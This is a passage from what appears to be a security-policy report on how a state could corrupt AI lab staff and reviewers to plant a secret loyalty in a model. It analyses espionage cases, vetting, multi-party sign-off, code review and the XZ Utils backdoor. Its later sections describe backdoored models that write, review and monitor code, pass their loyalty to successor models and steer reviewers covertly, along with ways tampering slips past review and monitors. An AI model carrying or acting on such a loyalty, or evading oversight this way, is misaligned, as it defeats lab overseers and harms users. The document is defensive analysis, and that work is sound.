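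The recommendation shows how one agent can bring in another even when everyone on the hiring team is loyal. Altering the code was also closer to tampering with a model than anything Fuchs or Abouammo did. But the missing money gave the victims a reason to investigate, and a secret loyalty might not cause a loss that anyone notices.

### Cases at AI companies

The Justice Department has charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with intercepting oral communications, alleging that he secretly recorded meetings. According to the department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), published on 13 October, Alfozan is a Saudi national who joined the company in July 2025. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the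 back of a television about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

Nobody has established that a state directed the recording. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who encouraged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). In October they suggested that he could have acted for personal gain, to help a foreign government, or both (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). But in November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage or acted as a foreign agent. The judge then approved his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" (Hindustan Times, *‘No spy story’*). At the same hearing, prosecutors said they had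 recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer.

On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody because of his communications with Saudi officials, and a hearing was due on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026). The trial is set for 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. OpenAI says it found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*). Even if every allegation is true, the case concerns recordings of what executives said in a room. Such recordings could still help a state work out which managers approve releases and whom it might try to recruit.

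Linwei Ding's case at Google went further in court. Ding, a software engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. During that time he was working with one Chinese company, and he later founded another. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. Google officials learned of his role in China three days after he resigned in December 2023, when they heard he had presented as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing (ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*).

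In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, writing that the trial had given no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day on the remaining counts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

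The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports charges against a group of three engineers from San Jose, who allegedly conspired to steal secrets from Google and other firms and sent some of the data to Iran. They are charged with trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice, but not with acting for Iran's government.

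Some prominent people think that foreign spies are already inside the labs. In 2019 the investor Peter Thiel publicly asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's AI work. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that he assumed China had fully penetrated the American labs and was downloading their research every night. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that people were surely trying to steal the labs' most valuable methods and might be succeeding. None of the three published evidence of a particular agent. Amodei's view is the easiest to accept, because he claimed less and because Ding copied files for about a year before Google found out. No state agent has been proven to be at a lab, but that is not very reassuring, given how long Hall and Seborer stayed hidden.

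### Why tampering may need more agents than theft

Nearly all of these cases are about stealing information, which takes only one person with access. A second thief in another team just adds more material. But a state that wants to build a secret loyalty into a model may need an engineer to prepare the training run, an approver to let it through and an auditor to overlook the result. Agents in unrelated jobs, such as sales, would be little use. The state has to recruit the people who hold the posts it needs or move its own agents into them, and its chances depend on how many posts it needs and how the lab fills them.

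In 1940 Guy Burgess, a Soviet agent, helped his friend and fellow agent Kim Philby get into MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. By 1944 Philby was running the MI6 section that countered Soviet espionage. At an AI lab, the comparable post would be in the team that investigates insiders or audits training runs. But the friendship also made Philby vulnerable. Burgess had been living in Philby's house in Washington, and when Burgess fled to Moscow in 1951, suspicion quickly fell on Philby.

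The Los Alamos method of keeping agents apart would be harder to use for tampering. Fuchs and Hall never had to act on the same document, whereas multi-party sign-off records the engineer's name next to the approver's. A handler could still keep the two agents from knowing about each other by telling the approver to accept certain requests without explaining who had made them or why. But anyone who later investigated one agent would find the other's name in the records. Sign-off therefore helps against a foreign state even when it fails to stop the run.

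A state might also need fewer agents if honest colleagues don't notice what it is doing. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor, which was discovered in 2024, spent about two years earning the trust of a volunteer software project and then needed only one trusted account. We therefore can't tell from past cases how many agents a state would need at a lab, but the cases show that states can recruit or place several people in one organisation and keep some of them secret for years.

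### Vetting

Vetting works best against people who lie about who they are. A lab can check identity documents in person, make new staff collect their laptops from an office and call former employers on numbers it has found itself. These steps cost little and would stop many North Korean applicants. The recommendation at the Serbian company suggests that labs should also give no extra weight to a reference from a colleague whom nobody has met.

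A state can also recruit people after they have passed the checks. Abouammo and Alzabarah already worked at Twitter when Saudi officials approached them. Checks also don't reliably catch people who are already spying. British security officials cleared Fuchs several times despite an old report that he was a communist, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. Repeated checks on outside jobs, unexplained money and travel are more likely to catch them. A routine search of company records might have shown that Ding had two undeclared roles at Chinese companies, one of them as chief executive. But such monitoring is intrusive, and people with family in another country will probably face more of it than their colleagues.

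Labs also have no access to the police and intelligence files that make government vetting more thorough, so they may want the host state's help against a foreign state. But if only people with government clearances can approve sensitive training runs, the government can decide who approves them.

A blunter option is to exclude foreign staff. At Los Alamos this would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, who were both born in New York. At Twitter it would have kept out Alzabarah but not Abouammo, an American citizen. The Manhattan Project would also have lost Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor while still an Italian citizen. AI labs depend on foreign talent at least as much. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States.

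Some of the excluded researchers would go to work for competitors. In 1955 the United States let the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen leave for China after holding him under suspicion for five years, and he later led the Chinese missile programme. American law also generally forbids employers from rejecting people for their nationality unless a law or government contract requires it.

If a lab is worried about its own government, excluding foreign staff has the same drawback as the June export order, because it leaves only the people whom that government can most easily pressure. A mixed team gives foreign states more people to approach, but it also makes it more likely that someone can leave and speak from abroad. The best hiring policy therefore depends on whether the lab fears its own government or a foreign state more.

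### Compartments

Compartments limit each employee to the information and systems that their own job requires. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed firmly in them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there talk across divisions so that they would solve problems faster. Fuchs could therefore learn about much more than his own calculations, while Greenglass, in the workshop, supplied mostly rough sketches and things he had overheard. Compartments reduced what one agent could steal, but the Soviet Union had agents in several of them.

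AI labs face the same trade-off between secrecy and speed. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened internal secrecy, and that staff working on its o1 model could discuss the project only with colleagues who had also been admitted to it. This makes theft harder, but it also cuts researchers off from people who might spot a mistake.

The compartments most useful against tampering restrict what people can change. An engineer who writes training data should not be able to edit the provenance log, and an approver should not be able to alter the code after approving it. A state then needs an agent in each role. Restricting what people can see is riskier, because each person may see only a harmless-looking part of a plot. The data reviewer sees ordinary contracts, the approver sees a legitimate purpose, and neither can compare the two. Anyone allowed to see everything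 then becomes the most valuable person to recruit. A lab could reduce this danger by letting many employees read the training records but very few change them, although wide read access would also give spies more to steal.

A host state could exploit compartments by asking the lab to classify one training run, clear five people to work on it and forbid them to discuss it. Other colleagues would notice a closed project, but they would have little reason to ask about it if the company already runs several.

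## How much protection do several sign-offs give when one actor can reach all the signers?

A lab asks a second person to approve a training run because two people are less likely to both be corrupt than one person is. Here, a corrupt signer is one who would knowingly approve a run that builds in a secret loyalty, and p is the probability that a given signer is corrupt. If the signers are independent, so that one person's corruption makes nobody else's more likely, the probability that all k of them are corrupt is p^k. With p at 1%, two signers give 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Three give one in a million, and five give one in ten billion, which is implausibly low for any group of colleagues.

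Nobody has measured p at an AI lab, so the 1% and all the other input probabilities below are illustrative. They are good enough for comparing rules, but not for estimating the risk at a particular company.

### When the signers share a weakness

In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation. The plant had backup safety systems, but their cables ran close together and the fire disabled many of them at once. Zio (2025) lists the fire as a common-cause failure in a lecture on nuclear risk, and warns that engineers who leave such failures out of their calculations grossly underestimate the danger.

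*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. If two pressure sensors share one connection to a pipe and solids plug it, the solids are the root cause, and the shared connection is the coupling factor that exposes both sensors. For signers, the root cause might be a government's decision to compel them, and the coupling factors would include a shared employer and a shared home country. A lab has little influence over its host state's decisions, so it mostly has to reduce the coupling factors.

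The beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, puts a number on this. A share β of each signer's risk comes from a cause that corrupts every signer together, and the rest is independent. The probability that all k signers are corrupt is then approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the common cause contributes 0.1%. For two signers, the independent part adds 0.9% times 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is therefore about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if the signers were fully independent. With five signers, the independent part is negligible, but the total is still about 0.1%.

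| Share of risk from a common cause (β) | One signer | Two signers | Three signers | Five signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.108% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.503% | 0.500% | 0.500% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.900% | 0.900% | 0.900% |

When β is 10%, adding a second signer cuts the risk by almost nine-tenths. A third cuts the remaining risk by only about 7%, and later ones add almost no protection. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes on data centres, gives a more extreme example with ten components that each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. If β is even 1%, the chance is one in 10,000.

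A widely used checklist for industrial safety equipment gives β values of 1% to 10% for sensors, and an older one goes up to 30%. Those figures are for accidental equipment failures. Against a host state, β could be close to 100%, because the most likely reason for an honest employee to approve a tampered run is an order that reaches all the signers. A foreign state usually has to recruit people one by one, so β should be lower, though one agent may recruit another.

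In 2004, thieves beat a two-person rule at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the gang took both managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help. They stole £26 million. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, use the case to show that background checks can't stop people from protecting their families. They also cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders. That figure suggests joint corruption is much more common than p^k would predict, though it isn't an estimate of β. Yet they also describe a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

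The beta-factor model overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that every signer gives in when the common cause occurs. Suppose a government pressures all the signers and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them give in is 90% with one signer, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. Under these assumptions, extra signers help if the rule requires every signature. But people watch what their colleagues do, so refusals would probably cluster. A government could also have the lab replace anyone who refused.

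### Agents among the people who can sign

Suppose 100 employees are eligible to approve training runs, five of them are agents of the same foreign state, and one of the five proposes a run. That leaves 99 possible approvers, including four agents. If the lab assigns one approver at random, the chance of getting an agent is 4/99, or about 1 in 25. If it assigns three, the chance that all are agents is 4/99 × 3/98 × 2/97, or about 1 in 39,000.

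If the proposer can choose the approvers and a handler has told the proposer whom to ask, the run is certain to pass. One randomly assigned approver therefore protects much better than three the proposer picks.

When people can choose their approvers, a larger staff also makes the control weaker, because it is more likely to include agents who can approve each other's requests. If each eligible employee independently has a 1% chance of being an agent, the chance of at least two agents is 0.4% in a group of 10 and 26% in a group of 100. A lab that widens the list of approvers to avoid delays should therefore assign them at random.

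The draw has to be hard to manipulate. If one approver is enough, an agent who could withdraw a request and resubmit it for a new draw would have a better-than-even chance of getting a fellow agent within 17 attempts. If three approvers are required, it would take about 27,000 attempts to have the same chance of drawing three fellow agents. The simplest remedy is to keep the same approvers when a request is resubmitted. The draw also protects less when few people are qualified to judge a run. If only ten employees are qualified and three of them are agents, an agent in that group who proposes a run has a 22% chance of drawing another agent as the single approver.

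A foreign state can lose an agent each time an attempt fails. Suppose honest approvers always recognise a tampered run and report it, and the lab then dismisses the proposer. The first agent succeeds with probability 4/99, the second with 3/98, the third with 2/97 and the fourth with 1/96, so the chance that any of them succeeds is about 10%. If all four fail, the state has lost four agents, and the fifth has nobody left to work with. The real chance of success is probably lower, because a lab that caught one agent would presumably look for others.

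A host state that uses compulsion loses much less when an approver refuses, because it may be able to forbid the approver to discuss the request and then try again. It can also wait until approvers are drawn and approach only those people. The lab could shorten the time between the draw and the signature, but that would not help if the government were prepared to pressure every eligible employee.

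Honest approvers also make mistakes. If each has a 20% chance of overlooking the tampering, a single random approver lets the run through 23% of the time. Three approvers who make mistakes independently let it through 1.2% of the time, which is hundreds of times the 0.003% risk from agents alone. But a well-disguised change may fool all three for the same reason, and then the risk is about 20% however many people sign.

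Adding signers can make each of them less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a similar warning about guards at nuclear plants in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. In one of his examples, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because people rely on their colleagues, so six guards provide no more security than none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result disappears if each extra guard instead lowers the others' remaining effectiveness by 15%. He also noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was, and recommended measuring it in security exercises. A lab could test its signers by occasionally submitting a deliberately bad request and counting how many object.

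### How many approvals to require

A k-of-n rule requires approval from k members of a panel of n. If all five members of a panel must approve a training run, any honest member can stop a bad run, but an agent on the panel can also block good ones. If each member independently has a 1% chance of being an agent, there is a 4.9% chance that the panel includes at least one. A foreign state might be content to slow down a rival, and an agent who kept raising security objections could pass for a diligent colleague. Honest members are also sometimes ill or on holiday, and a lab that had to stop training whenever one was away would soon start making exceptions.

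If any three of the five can approve a run, a state needs three agents to push through a bad run and three to block a good one. With the same 1% chance for each member, the chance that the panel has three or more agents is about 0.001%. In general, a panel that must stop t agents from either approving or blocking runs needs at least 2t + 1 members and should require t + 1 approvals. With fewer members, the honest ones could not reach t + 1 approvals without the agents' help.

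Changing the number of sign-offs required does not reduce the risk that a common cause defeats all the signers. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a system that needs one of two components to work with one that needs two of three. In the beta-factor model, the common-cause term is the same for both. If each signer has a 1% chance of failing (p) and 10% of those failures have a common cause (β), every k-of-n rule still carries a 0.1% risk from the common cause.

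The comparison changes if people sometimes refuse. If a government pressures all five members and each has a 10% chance of refusing, a unanimous panel gives in 59% of the time, compared with 99% for a panel that needs only three signatures. Unanimity is therefore better against a host state, but a majority rule is better if the main worry is that foreign agents will obstruct the lab's work. As a compromise, a lab could let three approvals start a run once people outside the panel have investigated any refusal. An honest member could then raise the alarm, and an agent who objected to everything could delay runs but not veto them.

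### Listing the people a state could corrupt together

The beta-factor model needs a value for β, and nobody knows how to measure it for signers at an AI lab. Cryptographers have a method that needs only a list of the sets of participants that might be corrupt at the same time, called an adversary structure. Many of their security proofs assume that an attacker can corrupt any participants, up to a fixed number. Hirt and Maurer (2000) use an adversary structure instead, in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*. Desmedt, Wang and Burmester, in *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, take the same approach to sending messages through a network, and call it unrealistic to assume that faults are independent.

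A multi-party sign-off rule is unsafe if any set on the list contains enough signers to approve a run, however unlikely it seems that any one of them would be corrupted. A panel drawn from 100 employees has an enormous number of possible subsets, but the lab has to list only the largest ones that a single actor could reach. The smaller sets are already covered, because a government that can reach everyone who lives in the United States can also reach any three of them.

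Take a panel of three signers. If all live in the United States, the American government can reach all three, and no k-of-n rule is safe. The result is different if one lives in the United States, one in Britain and one in Japan:

| Signers | Sets that could be corrupt together | Any two can approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | All three | Unsafe | Unsafe |
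| One in each country, with governments acting alone | Each signer separately | Safe, and no government can block a run | Safe, but any government can block a run |
| One in each country, with the American and British governments cooperating | The American and British signers together; the Japanese signer separately | Unsafe | Safe, but either side can block a run |

When the American and British governments cooperate, no rule can prevent both tampering and obstruction. The American and British signers form one corruptible set, and the Japanese signer, the only other member of the panel, forms another. To keep the Japanese signer from blocking a run alone, the rule must let the other two approve it, but the governments can corrupt those two together. A panel can be safe from both tampering and obstruction only if no two corruptible sets together include every signer.

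Hirt and Maurer found the same condition for a harder problem, in which several participants compute a result together without revealing their data to each other. The condition applies when corrupt participants follow the procedure but pool what they learn. If they may also break the procedure, security requires that no three sets on the list together cover all the participants.

Spreading signers over three countries helps less if they all work for one company. An American lab can threaten to fire its employees in London and Tokyo, and the American government can pressure the lab. The list then has to include a set containing everyone the lab employs, which makes every rule unsafe again. Foreign signers would at least need an employer that the host state can't control, and even then they might not see enough to judge the run.

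A host state might also remove the foreign signers with an order like the one Anthropic received in June. If the lab then let the remaining signers approve runs alone, a three-country panel would become an American one. The rule should therefore name the signers whose approval is necessary and require the run to stop if they lose access. The government could still stop the lab from training, but the signers it had shut out would be able to see that.

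### The nuclear two-person rule

The best-known form of multi-party sign-off is the rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. The US Air Force (2020) says the rule is meant to limit and detect opportunities for "a lone individual" to do something wrong or unauthorised. Both members of a pair must pass a reliability programme and know the task well enough to notice a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification can't form a pair, and the person who controls entry to a protected area can't form one with somebody inside it. According to Bunn, the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-man rule.

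AI labs could copy much of this. A second person who doesn't understand a training script can't check it, and two new employees should not be able to approve each other's runs. Banerjee and Aarne want multi-party authorisation for changes to datasets and data filters, and for deploying new models. But if the same three people sign off on all of these, a state still needs to corrupt only those three.

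The nuclear two-person rule offers much less protection against the person at the top. The rule is common throughout the chain of command, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), but several nuclear-armed states give one person the legal authority to order the use of the weapons, such as the president in the United States. The two officers in a missile launch centre check that the order is authentic, and then both have to turn their keys, but they have no role in deciding whether the order is justified. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training for missile duty, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

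An AI lab would have the same weakness if its approvers checked only that senior management had authorised a training run. A government that had won over the chief executive could then send a tampered run through the normal process, and honest approvers would sign it. Approvers could prevent this only if they knew what the run was meant to teach the model and had the right to refuse requests even from senior management.

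## Would code review catch the change?

A code reviewer reads the change itself, while someone signing off on a run reads only the request to start it. This makes code review a good control against a lone rogue insider. A government has more ways around it, because it may also control the reviewer, or may build the loyalty into the model using material that reviewers never read.

### What the reviewer sees

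When the engineer in the contract example edits the training script, a colleague sees the added and deleted lines, the engineer's explanation and the results of automatic tests. Anthropic described its own review process in an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Besides the human reviewer, a Claude model reads proposed changes and looks for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Other tests check that security rules still hold, for example that two machines barred from exchanging data still can't do so.

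A rogue insider would have to show the harmful lines to someone who knows what the script is for, and would need a convincing answer if the reviewer asked about them. Even if the reviewer missed them, the lines would stay in the project's history under the insider's name, and another colleague might come across them months later.

But the code is only part of what determines how a model behaves after training:

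| Part of the training run | What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The code that loads and filters the examples | The examples themselves |
| Reward signal | The code that requests and records a score | How the grading model or human graders judge particular answers |
| Run-time settings | The default values | The values someone enters when starting the run, including which weights it starts from |
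| Research code | Whatever researchers add to the shared codebase | Scripts that stay in a researcher's own workspace |

In the contract run, a reviewer could see that the script rewards answers a grading model approves, but could not tell from the script whether that model slightly favors one company's terms. At Anthropic, the reviewed codebases contained most of the significant code used directly in model development, but only some of the research code.

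Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to tamper with a model. They point out that security tools can flag a change to code, while poisoned data leaves its effect in the model's learned behaviour. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it assessed what would stop Mythos Preview from sabotaging later models. It rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against backdoors in code but weak protection against poisoned data. Those ratings concern a misbehaving model, though a human attacker would face some of the same checks.

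Code review can hinder even an attacker who relies on poisoned data, because it protects the filters that remove suspicious data. To weaken a filter, the attacker has to change its code, and a reviewer can ask why.

### When the author and the reviewer answer to the same state

If a foreign state controls both the author and the reviewer, the review won't stop the change, but the lab keeps a copy of it. Unlike a sign-off record, which shows only who approved a run, the review history also includes the code they approved. The state therefore needs every later reader of that code to miss the change too.

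Assigning reviewers at random, like assigning approvers at random, makes it harder for two agents to work together, but it helps less when few people are qualified to review the change. That may often be true of code, since each critical part of Anthropic's code has a named team that owns it.

A host state can order both the programmer and the reviewer to cooperate, and restrict who may read that part of the code. It can also give the change an official purpose. Code that copies certain users' conversations to an outside server would alarm most reviewers, but if the company's lawyers have explained that it carries out a surveillance directive, the reviewer may check that it works properly and approve it. No one has bribed or threatened this reviewer, who believes, perhaps correctly, that the change is lawful.

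### How often honest reviewers miss a flaw

An honest reviewer can also approve a harmful change because it looks ordinary. Experiments with software developers suggest this happens often. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Each developer found 2.33 on average, and nobody found them all. More experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

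If such reviewers missed flaws independently, two together would miss 44% of flaws and five would miss 13%. But like approvers, they will tend to miss the same ones. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues gave 146 developers code with a common type of flaw. Sixty of them couldn't find it even after the researchers warned them it was there.

In a later experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to concentrate on security made them eight times as likely to detect a flaw. A security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. Labs could easily do something similar by asking one reviewer of each training change to look only for sabotage.

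Evidence from real software is mixed. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read private data from web servers, passed a review by a core developer of the encryption library OpenSSL at the end of 2011 and went unnoticed until 2014. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few deliberately flawed changes to the Linux project. Linux's technical advisory board later concluded that the project's developers had caught or ignored every invalid one. The test was very small, but the flaws were planted, as a state's would be.

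The closest published measurement at an AI lab concerns ordinary bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that the company's engineers missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. No lab appears to have published how often its reviewers catch planted changes to training code. I expect reviewers to do worse there than with web applications, because a flaw in a web application breaks a known security rule, while a change in how a training script weights its examples can be a legitimate research choice.

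### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it mostly alone and without pay. In January 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October they sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, followed by further useful contributions.

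In April 2022 a person calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. In May another unknown person, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and Ens then suggested that he hand over part of the project. By the end of the month Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

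By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly, and first published a release in March 2023. That June a contributor called Hans Jansen proposed a way to make part of the program faster. Collin reworked the proposal himself, and the project adopted it. The backdoor later used this change, which looked like an ordinary speed improvement.

Jia Tan planted the backdoor in February 2024. On some Linux systems, it let anyone with a secret key run commands remotely. Jia Tan hid its working parts in what looked like sample files for testing the tools, and put the instructions that activated them in the release package but not in the public source code. A reviewer who read only the source code would have missed those instructions, a gap that reproducible builds are meant to close. In March, Jansen reappeared to ask the Debian project, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the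 new release.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than before and used a surprising amount of processor time. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the compromised releases had reached test versions of two Linux systems, Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

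Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether one person or several used the name. Kumar, Ens and Jansen left almost no other trace online, so most researchers assume they were part of the same operation. Many security experts suspected a state because of the patience and care involved, and some named Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most of Jia Tan's changes carried the time zone used in China, but a few carried an Eastern European one. The account was also active on Chinese holidays and quiet around Christmas. Someone in Eastern Europe may therefore have been posing as Chinese, but anyone able to fake a time zone could also have faked the working pattern.

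The campaign pressured Collin for about two months without any known bribe or threat. It made a tired volunteer feel that he was letting people down, and then offered him help. Strangers can't take over a lab's codebase by email, because the lab knows who its employees are and pays them to review. But agents inside a lab could complain about slow reviewers in the same way, and honest colleagues with deadlines would probably join in. A host state could openly put the same pressure on reviewers by setting a tight delivery date for a government contract.

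Jansen's speed improvement is better evidence than XZ that careful reviewers miss backdoors. An honest expert worked on Jansen's change and saw nothing wrong, whereas by 2024 Jia Tan could publish XZ releases without anyone else's approval. Freund also had advantages that outsiders would lack with an AI lab. He could inspect the code because it was public, and the backdoor slowed his computer down, while a secret loyalty might have no such side effect.

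### AI agents as authors and reviewers

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers' workload depends on the amount of code. By November, Claude's share had passed 90%, according to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the announcement and examines how labs are delegating their research to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

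Agents also help with training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeed on their own in 35% of tasks that involve launching runs and 79% of those that involve monitoring them. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do at these companies. For OpenAI, they rely on its March 2026 account of how it monitors internal coding agents, which implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' work sessions went to people for review. For Anthropic, they combine two of its reports. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, so the total is 50 to 100 million a week. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that people read about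 50 transcripts a week, which is at most about 0.0001% of that total.

These percentages are for transcripts, not code review. A transcript records what an agent did during a task, and most of that never becomes part of the shared codebase. In April, Anthropic said that people still reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor on Anthropic's most-used internal platform also examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

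Still, people can't read eight times as much code with the same care. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if it can't keep up with what Claude writes. Earlier in the year, as Pistillo and colleagues note, the company warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

A human reviewer may also rely too much on the AI's account of its own work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a typical lab reviews code written by an agent. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and so tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers too. Over time, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what is normal.

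Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe reviewers, but their concern has some support from an experiment that Pistillo and colleagues cite. In the experiment, AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. Someone who controlled an honest reviewer's AI agent could thus influence the reviewer without contacting them.

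### Can a state control an AI reviewer?

An AI reviewer has no family, visa or career that a state could threaten. It can read every proposed change, even when there are a thousand in a day, and compare each with the rest of the codebase. If a foreign state has recruited both a change's author and its human reviewer, the change still has to get past the AI, which makes infiltration harder unless the state can influence the AI too.

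But somebody has to write the AI reviewer's instructions and choose its model. In April, Anthropic's reviewer was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with a written prompt. Anyone who could change that prompt could affect the review of every later change. Published documents identify the access controls and automatic tests, but not who writes the rules behind them. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar dependence on the people who set a lab's policies, whose decisions shape the coding standards, agents' instructions, review requirements and monitors' alarm thresholds all at once. Their analysis deals with honest people gradually relaxing standards, but a state could use the same positions to relax them deliberately.

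An attacker could also get a change past review by tampering with the reviewer's weights. If the same model writes code, reviews it and monitors the other agents, a loyalty built into that model could affect all three tasks. The model could then help pass the loyalty on to its successor. Pistillo and colleagues describe this kind of cycle for models that acquire bad goals by accident, and warn that AI monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch. In the beta-factor model, copies of one AI reviewer have a β close to 100%, so ten copies protect against tampering only slightly better than one.

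Whether replacing human reviewers with an AI leaves a state with fewer people to corrupt depends on how many reviewers its plan has to get past. Suppose the state needs to get changes past twenty different human reviewers, each with a 10% chance of refusing an order. The chance that all twenty comply is 12%. If an AI does the reviewing and two people maintain it, the chance that both comply is 81%. For a single change, AI review makes the state's task slightly harder, because it needs two maintainers to comply instead of one reviewer. A lab that keeps its human reviewers and adds the AI gets more protection in both cases, provided the humans actually read the code.

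A lab could focus its limited human attention on the AI reviewer itself. The reviewer's instructions are short compared with the code it checks, and they should change rarely enough for several people to read every edit. The lab could also run a second reviewer based on another developer's model, since an order to the first developer would not change that model. If both developers are in the same country, however, its government can give orders to both. A foreign model might have its own loyalty, but it would be unlikely to share the first model's, so the lab could investigate whenever the two disagreed.

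Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting harmless test flaws among the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors this way, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers. Planted flaws would show how often an honest reviewer misses a flaw. They would be less useful against a reviewer that a state had altered to let the state's own changes through, because that reviewer could still catch every test flaw.

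## Would data provenance logs still show what went into a model?

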